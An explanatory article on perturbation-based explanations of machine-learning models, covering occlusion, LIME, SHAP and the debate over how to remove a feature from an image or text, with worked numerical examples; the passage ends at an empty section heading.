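# Removing a feature from an image or a text, and what it means for perturbation-based explanations

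## How explanations by removal work

A perturbation-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by changing parts of the input and recording how the output changes. If a program labels a photograph "dog" but drops the label when someone covers the animal's face, the face presumably mattered. Such explanations are common for both images and text, and researchers are still developing new ones. For example, *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) masks parts of the input to models that answer questions about pictures, to measure how far the answers come from the wording alone. Every pixel in a photograph must have some value, so removing a feature means replacing it with something else, and the replacement affects the result. Researchers disagree about what the replacement should be, and about whether the results explain the model at all.

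Much of this work concerns classifiers. A trained classifier is a function $f$ that takes a complete input and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a typical one, which takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each (150,528 numbers) and returns 1,000 probabilities, one for each kind of object in the photo collection ImageNet. Training on 1.3 million labelled photographs set the network's weights. Anyone with the network can print out the weights, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that such models perform too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from them.

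An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output. A feature here is whatever unit the method removes: a pixel, a patch, a word, a sentence, or sometimes a property of the whole text, such as its tone. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call such explanations local because they concern one prediction and don't describe how the model behaves in general.

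People want attributions partly to meet legal demands for reasons (Chen and colleagues mention European data protection rules and American credit law) and partly because a model can be right for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example of a model that was right for bad reasons. Its classifier sorted old internet discussion posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right, but the attributions showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A second version, trained without many of the words that predicted the class only by accident, got 88.6% of the original test posts right, so test accuracy alone would have favored the first. On a fresh set of web pages about religion, however,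 the second version scored 69.0% and the first scored 57.3%.

Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with the image regions that most influenced each prediction marked. After seeing the explanations, the number of students who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who thought it was relying on the snow rose from 12 to 25. The group was small and already knew some machine learning, but catching shortcuts like this is a major purpose of attributions.

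### Occlusion

The simplest method is the one Zeiler and Fergus used. They wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or guessed from the surroundings. So they placed a grey square over one part of the image, ran the network, wrote down the probability of the correct class, moved the square, and went on until it had covered every part. The results form a map. Where the probability drops sharply, the covered region mattered. If $f(x)$ now stands for the probability of the one class under examination, the score of region $i$ is

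$$a_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with region } i \text{ covered}).$$

In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian". With the face covered and the ball visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the network's strongest internal response came from lettering on the bodywork, but the output depended most on the wheel. The map showed this dependence, which the internal responses alone would not have revealed.

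Occlusion takes little computation, one run of the model per region, but it removes only one region at a time. Suppose an image contains two dogs and either would be enough for the label. Covering either dog alone changes nothing, so both score zero. Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar problem when they tested a procedure that deletes words one by one. On decision trees, which classify through a chain of yes-or-no tests, deleting a single word often had no effect.

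### LIME

Their own method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), removes several features at once. The features are the words of a text or the superpixels of an image, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. LIME works as follows.

1. It draws a random selection of the features to keep and switches the others off. A switched-off word disappears from the text; a switched-off superpixel turns grey.
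2. It runs $f$ on the altered input and stores the output.
3. It repeats this some thousands of times and gives each altered input a weight, which is larger the closer that input is to the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the stored outputs.

The linear model has the form

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. The fit makes the weighted sum of squared differences between $g$ and $f$ as small as it can while using no more than a set number of features, ten for instance. The coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attribution. Nothing in the procedure looks inside $f$, so it works on any classifier.

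To check the results, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to simple models that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words an explanation should include. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also acknowledge two limits. A straight-line fit can fail if the model curves sharply even near the input, and the choice of features restricts what an explanation can express. For example, a list of present and absent patches can't show that a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

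### Shapley values and SHAP

Occlusion asks what happens when one feature leaves an otherwise complete input. One could as well ask what the feature adds to an empty input, or to a half-empty one, and the answers will often differ. The Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 paper in game theory, averages over all of these cases. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. If we know the profit $v(S)$ for every possible group $S$, we can pay each employee the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins a group. For features the formula is

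$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ runs over every subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracket holds what $i$ adds to $S$. The fraction is the probability that, if the features arrive in random order, exactly those in $S$ come before $i$.

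Take a two-word review, "not bad", and a classifier that returns the probability that a review is positive. The outputs are invented.

| Words present | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.50 |
| "not" only | 0.40 |
| "bad" only | 0.10 |
| "not bad" | 0.70 |

With two features both fractions equal ½, so

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac12(0.40-0.50) + \tfrac12(0.70-0.10) = 0.25,$$

$$\phi_{\text{bad}} = \tfrac12(0.10-0.50) + \tfrac12(0.70-0.40) = -0.05.$$

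The scores add up to 0.20, the difference between the outputs for the full review (0.70) and the empty one (0.50). Occlusion gives "not" 0.60 and "bad" 0.30 on the same four numbers, since removing either word from the full phrase lowers the output by that amount. LIME's linear fit gives 0.37 and 0.07 if each missing word halves an example's weight. So depending on the method, "bad" counts for the positive verdict, hardly counts, or counts slightly against it, even though all the arithmetic is correct. Attribution methods also disagree on real models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order of features.

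Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the Shapley value to wide use under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They justified it by proving that, among all attributions of the linear form that LIME uses, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores and the constant $\phi_0$ sum to the model's output; a feature absent from the input scores zero; and if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset, its score does not fall. They also showed that a LIME-style fit yields the Shapley values with the right weights. These weights are infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces the fit through those two points. In the example, the fit must equal 0.50 and 0.70 there, and splitting the remaining error equally between the one-word cases again gives scores of 0.25 and −0.05.

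This version, Kernel SHAP, is useful in practice because the exact formula needs $v$ for all $2^d$ subsets. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 subsets, which Sarpong and Commey put at about the practical limit. Beyond that, methods sample subsets. A large language model can also produce different outputs for the same input on different runs. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, note that the guarantees assume a deterministic model, and work out when they still hold if the model is not deterministic.

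The uniqueness proof singles out one way of dividing credit, but only once somebody has fixed $v$. It doesn't determine which $v$ to use. An employee can be absent by staying at home, but the proof doesn't settle what it means for a word or an image patch to be absent.

### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found 26 methods in the literature that measure a feature's influence by removing it. They described each method by the same three choices: how it removes features, which output it records, and how it summarises the effects. They list fourteen ways of removing features, six kinds of output and eight kinds of summary.

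Some methods record something other than the probability of a class. The permutation test, an older technique, shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and records how much the model's errors grow, so it describes the model's general behaviour rather than a single prediction. Methods can also summarise the outputs with something other than a difference or a Shapley value. RISE, a method for images, repeatedly blanks out random halves of a picture and scores each region by the average output when that region was visible. Other methods return a small set of features that suffices for the prediction instead of scores.

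| Method | Removal | Output recorded | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | grey patch | one prediction | drop when one region is missing |
| LIME (images) | default colour, such as grey | one prediction | coefficients of a weighted linear fit |
| RISE | zeros | one prediction | average output when the region is visible |
| Kernel SHAP | values from other examples | one prediction | Shapley value |
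| Permutation test | values from other examples | error over a dataset | rise in error |

The three choices are independent. In the longer *Explaining by Removing* (2020), Covert and colleagues recombined them into more than 60 new methods. One can therefore hold two choices fixed and vary the third. For example, occlusion and Prediction Difference Analysis record the same output and summarise it in the same way. They differ only in how they fill the gap. Occlusion uses a uniform patch, while Prediction Difference Analysis uses values that are likely given the neighbouring pixels.

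Removal is the awkward choice because every method in the table needs the model's output for an input with parts missing. Covert and colleagues represent this output as a function $F(x, S)$ that equals $f(x)$ when $S contains all the features, and that doesn't depend on the values of features outside $S$. The model $f$ itself accepts only complete inputs. The network of Zeiler and Fergus, for example, needs a number in each of its 150,528 places and can't compute anything if some are empty. Lundberg and Lee say that most models can't handle missing features, and define SHAP with a stand-in, the average output over possible values of those features. A few methods train additional models that accept partial inputs, while the rest keep $f$ and fill in the missing parts. Of the four outputs in the "not bad" example, a real classifier can produce only the 0.70 without further decisions. The other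 three depend on what it receives in place of the missing words.

When a feature is removed, the model may receive an input unlike anything in its training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) defines an out-of-distribution input as one that does not come from the data distribution used in training. For example, a review in which a placeholder symbol replaces a word is out-of-distribution for a classifier whose training texts never contained that symbol.

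## Why a pixel, a word or a style has no absent state

An unfamiliar input is one problem that removal can cause. Two others often occur with it, and distinguishing the three is useful because they have different remedies.

The most basic problem is that no input value means "unknown". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example. Suppose a model has learned from patient records that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and someone enters zero for a missing measurement. Zero describes a patient with fatally low blood sugar, not one whose blood sugar is unmeasured. An average value doesn't mean "unknown" either, because it describes a healthy patient.

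The altered input may also be unlike the training data. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* that neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on such inputs. If so, removing almost any feature lowers the probability, which makes unimportant features look important.

Finally, the rest of the input may still reveal the removed feature, which is called leakage. If "neither" is removed from "Neither the plot nor the acting works", a reader can infer it from "nor". In a photograph, the pixels around a small gap usually show what was in it.

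Any of the three can occur without the others. For example, designers might train a text classifier with a symbol for "unknown word", using it at most once per text. The symbol does mean "unknown", but a text with half its words replaced by it would still be unlike the training data. If the designers also trained the model on such texts, it could still infer "neither" from "nor". The score for "neither" would then be close to zero even if the model uses the word whenever it is there. That score is a fair measure of what the word adds to the rest of the sentence, but a poor measure of whether the model uses it.

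### A model with two pixels

A very small model shows the first problem by itself. It takes two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2.$$

The image has a dark pixel, $x_1 = 0.3$, and a white one, $x_2 = 1.0$, so the output is 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9. Suppose that every combination of brightnesses was common in the training data and that neither pixel helps to predict the other. Then no replacement creates an unfamiliar image, and no information about a replaced pixel leaks through the other one. If pixel $i$ has weight $w_i$, replacing its brightness with $r$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - r)$, where a negative value means an increase.

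| Replacement | Effect of replacing the dark pixel (weight 3) | Effect of replacing the white pixel (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | lowers the output by 0.9 | lowers it by 1.0 |
| Grey (0.5) | raises it by 0.6 | lowers it by 0.5 |
| White (1) | raises it by 2.1 | leaves it unchanged |

With black, the two pixels support the output almost equally. With grey, they have opposite effects. With white, the first pixel has a large effect against the output and the second seems to have none. We know everything about this model, and every number in the table is correct. The numbers differ because each row compares the image with a different alternative.

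Shapley values also depend on how a pixel is removed. In a linear model, a pixel adds the same amount whichever other pixels are present, so averaging over every order of adding them gives the same numbers as the table. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) finds the same dependence in linear models of any size. If removal sets a pixel to zero, its effect is its weight times its brightness. If removal adds random noise to the pixel instead, its average effect depends only on its weight. In the example, removing pixels by setting them to black makes the white pixel slightly more important than the dark one, while using noise between 0 and 1 makes the dark pixel three times as important as the white one.

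A white replacement can't give a white pixel any credit, because replacing it changes nothing, as the zero in the last row of the table shows. Sturmfels and colleagues show the same effect with integrated gradients. This method starts from a replacement image, moves gradually towards the original and adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each sum by the difference between the pixel and its replacement, which is zero for every black pixel if the replacement image is black. For a photograph of a killer whale, the resulting map failed to highlight the black parts of the whale.

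LIME and SHAP have the same problem when they fill gaps with the mean colour. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if a superpixel already has that colour throughout, removing it leaves the image unchanged, so its score must be zero.

### What can fill a gap in an image

A person can ignore part of a picture, but a convolutional network, the kind that Zeiler and Fergus used, slides small filters across the whole image. It therefore has no way to leave a region blank, as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) note in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. Researchers have tried many ways to fill the removed region. Picard and colleagues tested eleven, and the table groups these with some that Covert and colleagues and Sturmfels and colleagues describe.

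| Replacement | What the region then contains |
|---|---|
| Black, white, grey or a random colour | a flat patch, usually with a sharp edge |
| Mean or median colour of the dataset | a flat patch, greyish for most photo collections |
| Mean colour of the same image | a flat patch in the picture's overall tint |
| Neighbouring pixels, extended inwards | a continuation of the surroundings |
| Random noise | a texture like television static |
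| Blur | the rough shapes and colours of the original |
| The image's own pixels, shuffled | the original colours without their arrangement |
| Scrambled frequencies | part of the original pattern |
| The most distant value for each pixel | something like a harsh negative of the original |

(Scrambling frequencies means treating the image as a sum of wave patterns and mixing up either their strengths or their positions.)

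All of these replacements are themselves content. Du and colleagues warn that a green patch can add evidence for grass, and the commonly used colours have similar effects. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that when they covered a prairie grouse with black, the network often classified it as a "black grouse", a different bird. Black is popular because inputs near zero are thought to be neutral for a simple model. Jain and colleagues object that this no longer holds when the model adds its own constants or when only part of the image is black. They also see no clear justification for noise or blur.

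Blurring a region leaves information about the original in the image, although many people see it as the natural way to remove a feature because a blurred region seems to hold less. Covert and colleagues require that the output for a partial input doesn't depend on the removed values, and a blurred region is computed from those values. According to Sturmfels and colleagues, blur also favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes and so gets little credit. Noise avoids this, but a random value will sometimes fall close to the original and produce a low score by chance. Averaging over many draws reduces this effect. It also means that the explainer has to choose a distribution instead of a colour, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether that merely postpones the problem.

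Picard and colleagues tested whether the fillings carry information for a network by giving a standard image classifier pictures made only of filling. If a filling carried no information, the classifier should have given all the classes about the same probability. For most fillings, it gave one class a high probability. A confident prediction on an all-grey picture doesn't show how a small grey patch affects the prediction for a photograph, but it is a strong reason to doubt that grey is neutral.

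They also measured how much each filling removes, using the fall in the network's class scores, and how unfamiliar it makes the image, using the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the standard fillings, those that removed more also took the image further from the training data. So picking a milder filling to avoid unfamiliar inputs will probably leave more of the feature in place.

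The researchers then searched for pictures that would bring a network's last internal layer to zero, so that no evidence for any class reached the output. These pictures removed information while introducing less unfamiliarity, but they looked very different from one network to the next. What counts as empty seems to depend on the model, and we can learn little about it from people's sense that a grey rectangle hides something.

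### The outline of the gap

Even a mask in a perfectly neutral colour would leave an edge. If a mask covers a pair of sunglasses exactly, it has the shape of sunglasses, and a network may recognise them from its outline. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore split the effect of a mask into the loss of the content, the new colour and the shape of the mask.

To isolate shape, they took photographs that a network classified correctly and covered the object with a mask that exactly matched its outline. Then they cut the mask into quarters and moved each to the opposite corner of the picture. The rearranged mask hides the same area in the same colour, but its outline no longer matches the object's. It also tends to leave parts of the object visible, so the network should do much better with it. For classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, the improvement was small when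 the mask was black or grey. It was much larger with their own technique, which keeps the network from processing the covered region. For T-shirts, the network could even do better when the shirt was completely covered. They say colour may explain part of this, because sunglasses are often black and obelisks grey.

The shape of a mask can also suggest something that was never in the picture. When small black squares cover a photograph at random, the pattern resembles a maze or a crossword, and convolutional networks often classify the image as one of these. Jain and colleagues call such shifts in prediction missingness bias. A plain rectangle would hide an object's outline, but a rectangle over a person's sunglasses also covers the nose, and the network may associate rectangles with boxes or crates.

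### Four ways to remove "not"

Jain and colleagues write that we can easily remove words from sentences, in contrast to objects in images, and Balasubramanian and Feizi say much the same. They are right in one respect, because a text has no fixed length. A classifier accepts a four-word sentence as readily as a five-word one, so nothing has to fill the gap.

Removing a word from a sentence produces another sentence with its own meaning. The table shows four common ways to remove "not" from "The film was not bad".

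| Operation | What the model receives | Grammar | Meaning | Place of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "The film was bad" | correct | reversed | moves from fifth to fourth |
| Put in a mask token | "The film was ▢ bad" | one word hidden | open: "not", "very" and "so" all fit | fifth |
| Set the embedding to zero | the other four words and a row of zeros | no word has this form | undefined | fifth |
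| Block attention | the other four words, with a gap in the numbering | jumps from third place to fifth | probably reversed | fifth |

Deleting the fourth word leaves an ordinary sentence, so unfamiliarity isn't a problem here. The deletion measures the difference between "not bad" and "bad". Someone may want to know that difference, but it isn't the effect of having no information about the fourth word.

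The mask token comes closer to "unknown". It stands in for hidden words when language models such as BERT learn to predict those words from their context. It normally doesn't occur when people train such a model further, for instance to classify reviews. Kim and colleagues therefore left it out of their comparison, saying that it would obviously cause the out-of-distribution problem.

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a model represents a token, and a zero embedding replaces every number with zero. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) uses a gradual version. Multiplying the list by 0.25, for example, shortens the vector without changing its direction, so a word can be three-quarters removed. This is convenient for computation, but a written sentence cannot contain a quarter of a word such as "not".

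The word "zero" can also mislead. Kim and colleagues describe the standard method as replacing a token with zero, but in their software token number zero is the padding token, which programs use to bring short texts up to a common length. Similarly, an "unknown word" token usually stands for a word outside the model's vocabulary, not for a word that could have been anything.

Blocking attention removes a token inside the network. In a transformer, the design behind BERT, each position gathers information from the others, and blocking sets the removed token's weight to zero so that no position can use it. The remaining words, "The film was" and "bad", keep their positions, but a model that is not very sensitive to the gap will process the sentence much as if someone had deleted the word.

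Hase and colleagues measured how much these choices matter. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on film reviews and on a task about pairs of sentences, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Each operation removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the operation itself. Mask tokens and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. On film reviews, zero embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocked attention did. The mask token was presumably one of the milder choices for these models because it appeared so often in their original training, though Kim and colleagues' worry about it was reasonable.

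*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, blocked attention and mask tokens, so they depend less on any single operation. But averaging over three alternatives still doesn't reproduce the absence of a word.

### Why language researchers disagree

Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, write that it is not straightforward to define the absence of a feature, and warn that models may behave erratically on inputs padded with neutral symbols. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, give a reason to doubt that words are easy to remove. A classifier might treat any ungrammatical text as negative but correctly label "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting "masterpiece"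 leaves "It's a", which the classifier would label negative, so the word gets a high score, as it should. But "a" would also get a high score, because "It's masterpiece" is ungrammatical too. In a negative review, every word whose deletion breaks the grammar would seem irrelevant, because the label would stay negative. The scores would mostly reflect how the classifier responds to grammar rather than sentiment.

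Kim and colleagues report a real case that resembles this thought experiment. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. When they replaced the second comma with the padding token, the probability fell to 0.890, so the comma appeared to contribute 0.089. With "a" in the same place the probability was 0.977, and with "not" it was 0.457. The padding token probably disturbed the model, since it seems unlikely that the comma made the review positive.

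Harbecke and Alt add that the output for a text without the feature is not properly defined, because the classifier was not built to score incomplete texts. It does score a shortened sentence, but only by treating it as complete. The vision researchers are comparing words with pixels, and deleting a word does avoid having to choose a replacement colour. The language researchers, however, want to know whether the output still shows what the missing word contributed, and they have reason to doubt it because deleting a word can make the sentence ungrammatical.

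### The choice of unit

Changing the size of the unit that a method removes changes what the explanation measures, not just how sharp the map is.

In the earlier "not bad" example, removing "not" lowers the output by 0.60, and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.30. Removing the whole phrase as one unit lowers it by only 0.20, less than removing either word alone. All three numbers are correct, but the first two measure how each word changes the other's effect, while the third measures how much the whole phrase contributes to the output.

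The effect of deleting text also depends on the size of the unit deleted. Many language models split long words into pieces, so "unwatchable" might reach the model as "un" and "watchable". Deleting "un" turns an insult into faint praise, while deleting the whole word removes the judgement.

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and covering one seldom changes the model's output because its neighbours show nearly the same thing. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels divide the picture into 196 squares, which are large enough to hide an eye or an ear but don't follow the boundaries of objects. Segments follow the edges in the image and correspond better to things that people can name. In a picture of a dog in its owner's arms, an example from Jain and colleagues, covering the owner tests whether the model relies on the presence of a person, and covering the snout tests whether it needs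 that part of the dog. However, the outline of a covered segment may reveal the object.

The unit also affects how unfamiliar the altered image is. Balasubramanian and Feizi divided images in three ways, with about the same number of pieces each time, and blacked out the pieces in random order. A standard network's accuracy, averaged over the whole course of removal, was 0.395 and 0.347 with two kinds of irregular segment and 0.181 with square patches. Accuracy was lower with squares at least partly because black squares scattered over a picture look like a crossword. Attributions based on squares may therefore differ from those based on segments, even if the model, filling and arithmetic are the same.

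### Style

Some features have no specific location. The sentence "I would be grateful if you could send the report by Friday" is formal, but no single word makes it so. The formality comes from the conditional, the indirect request, the choice of "grateful" and the lack of slang or contractions. Deleting "grateful" leaves a broken sentence that is still rather formal, and deleting every word that contributes to the tone would leave hardly any sentence. Removing patches from an image raises the same problem for the sepia photograph that Ribeiro and colleagues mention, because the tint covers the whole picture.

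Some signs of tone, such as an exclamation mark or a "please", do sit in one place. Deleting them makes the tone flatter or more abrupt, but the text still has a tone. Every sentence is formal to some degree, just as every pixel has some brightness, so "removing" a text's formality can only mean changing it. In practice, this means rewriting the text to make the same request at a different level of formality.

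The explainer then has to choose the new style, and the choice matters as much as it did for the two pixels. Suppose a model rates how professional a message is, and gives 0.80 to the sentence above, 0.90 to "Please send the report by Friday" and 0.60 to "Can you get me that report by Friday?" Formality lowers the rating by 0.10 compared with the plain version, but raises it by 0.20 compared with the casual one. Plainness is also a style, and this model rates it the highest of the three, so the plain version is not a neutral baseline.

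## First view: use a fixed or unrelated value and question the model as it is

On the first view, removing a feature always means comparing the actual input with another input. If no replacement is neutral, then rather than look for one, the explainer should state which other input they chose, run the unmodified model on it and report how the output differs.

The argument for this view is that an explanation of a model should describe the function the model computes. A trained classifier processes a photograph with a black square in it by the same calculation as any other photograph. In the photographs that Ribeiro and colleagues used, wolves always stood in snow, so nobody can tell whether the classifier uses the wolf or the snow without separating them. A method that filled the background with whatever usually surrounds a wolf might put the snow back. Similarly, to learn whether a plant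 responds to light or warmth, experimenters change the light and hold the temperature steady, even though sunshine brings both.

The method also has practical advantages. It needs no second model, whose mistakes could end up in the explanation, and someone else can repeat the test from a description as short as "removed patches are black".

### Fixed and independent replacement

Let $x_S$ stand for the features that stay and $\bar S$ for the set of removed features. Fixed replacement takes all the missing values from a single reference input $b$:

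$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, b_{\bar S}).$$

The reference might be an all-black image or a real example, such as the record of a loan applicant whom the bank approved. Independent replacement instead averages over many examples:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

Here $X'$ is an example drawn at random from the data, independently of $x_S$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such draws. To remove the background from a picture of a dog, we would replace it with the same region of another photograph, perhaps of a bridge or a plate of food, and run the model. We would then repeat this with more photographs and average the outputs. Conditional replacement, the main alternative, would use only backgrounds that are likely to appear around that dog.

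### The causal argument

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the best-known argument for ignoring $x_S$ when drawing replacement values. They were responding to SHAP, for which Lundberg and Lee had defined $v(S)$ by conditional replacement. Because this is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee's software used independent replacement as an approximation, and other researchers then worked on better approximations. Janzing and his co-authors argue that the definition was wrong and that independent replacement is correct.

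Supporters of this view distinguish a feature of an object from the number the model receives. An applicant's age is a fact about a person and may well be correlated with income. The age field on the form holds only a number, and changing it doesn't change the income field. On this view, to explain the model we need to know only how the fields affect the output, not how age and income affect each other in the world.

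The argument then uses a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that an applicant is 60, we should revise our guess about the income. If we set the age field to 60, we learn nothing about the income, so the other fields should keep the distribution they had. Pearl writes the second case with a "do":

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X'_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

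where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is independent replacement.

Their example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and ignores the second. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The table shows $v(S)$ for the input (1, 1).

| Inputs kept | Conditional replacement | Independent replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
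| first only | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two kinds of replacement differ in the third row. If we keep the second input and draw a first input that fits it, we always draw a 1. With conditional replacement, the Shapley value of the second input is therefore ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, although the model never uses that input. With independent replacement it is zero, and the first input receives the full 0.5. Defenders of conditional replacement can answer that the second input helps to predict the output, so the dispute is partly about whether an explanation should cover the data as well as the model.

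Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments, which add less than the argument does. They used linear models, defined a feature's correct score as its weight times its distance from the average, and compared this score with Shapley values computed by independent and by conditional replacement. Over 1,000 runs on smartphone motion data, and in simulations, independent replacement came closer. But in a linear model, independent replacement yields exactly that score, apart from sampling error, so someone who prefers conditional replacement would reject this definition of the correct score.

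Their conclusion has influenced practice. TreeSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, now uses independent replacement, according to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022). Other researchers apply the idea of setting a feature to the world outside the computer. In *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), setting a feature also changes whatever that feature causes. If exercise lowers weight, setting a patient's exercise also shifts their weight. Unlike Janzing's version, this requires knowing what causes what.

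### Shapley values with one reference input

Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof does not specify $v$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) finds so many ways to choose it, with such different results, that it calls the uniqueness result "meaningless" in practice. The paper recommends fixed replacement, which it calls Baseline Shapley.

Their criticism of conditional replacement includes a case with real data. They trained a linear model on ten measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, and the model ignored seven of the ten. Conditional replacement, which averaged over matching patients, still gave those seven nonzero scores, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Matching also fails when measurements are precise. If no other patient shares any of a patient's exact values, fixing any one measurement leaves only that patient's own record, so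 all ten measurements get the same score, whatever the model does with them. Looser matching avoids this, but the scores then depend on how loose it is.

They also prove that, apart from some technicalities, Baseline Shapley is the only method comparing an input with a reference input that meets a certain list of conditions. An unused feature must score zero. Changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change its score. If the model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. The method must treat interchangeable features equally, and when models are added together, their scores must add up too. *Explaining Risks* (2025) adopts Baseline Shapley for financial models because it preserves such conditions better than other Shapley variants, and *BSED* (2023) applies it to programs that locate objects in images.

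The theorem assumes a reference input, so it can't show that explainers should use one, or which one. It also depends on the list of conditions, and a different list makes integrated gradients the unique method. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input (5, 1) and the reference (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives them 180 and 36. The two methods also query the model on different inputs. With a black reference image, integrated gradients uses darkened copies of the photograph, while Baseline Shapley uses mixtures of real and black pixels, which Sundararajan and Najmi concede are less realistic.

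People who hold this view like being able to choose a reference that fits what someone wants to know. Suppose a loan model adds 3 points for a school diploma and 0.1 for each year of age, and the bank turns down a 25-year-old without a diploma. Compared with a 45-year-old who has a diploma, the applicant loses 3 points for the diploma and 2 for age. Compared with a 25-year-old who has one, the applicant loses 3 points for the diploma and none for age. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest the second kind of reference, which matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change. It suits someone deciding what to do next, but it would badly mislead someone checking whether the bank discriminates by age, because age would score zero however heavily the model relied on it.

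### Averaging over many references

When no single reference is an obvious choice, the explainer can draw many from the data, say 100, compute Baseline Shapley scores against each and average the scores. This gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs over the references for each subset and putting those averages into the Shapley formula, as Kernel SHAP does. The number of model runs grows with the number of references, so 1,000 subsets and 100 references need 100,000 runs.

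Averaging a pixel's scores over several references can hide how much they differ. In the earlier two-pixel model, the dark pixel scores +0.9 against black and −2.1 against white. If half the references are black and half white, its average score is −0.6, which matches neither comparison. A single grey reference gives the same score, because in a linear model averaging over references is the same as using the average reference. In other models the two methods can give different scores.

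The scores also depend on whether the missing values come from one example or from several. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, and the data contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. If both values come from the same example, the average output is 0.5. If each comes from a different example, combinations such as (0, 1) appear and the average falls to 0.25. For the input (1, 1), each feature then scores 0.25 in the first case and 0.375 in the second. Janzing and his co-authors recommend drawing the removed features together from one example, which breaks the dependence between removed and kept features but preserves the dependence among the removed ones.

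Scores averaged over references depend on how unusual a value is. Suppose a model adds two inputs that can each be 1 or 2, and both are 2. If the first input is 2 in 90% of the data and the second in only 10%, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this a flaw in averaging. Janzing and his co-authors think it is right, since an ordinary value does little to explain an unusual total. Both positions are reasonable, but the example shows that averaging still requires choosing a reference, which is now a population. Comparing an applicant with all applicants will give different scores from comparing the same applicant with approved ones.

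### Deleting the sources of an answer

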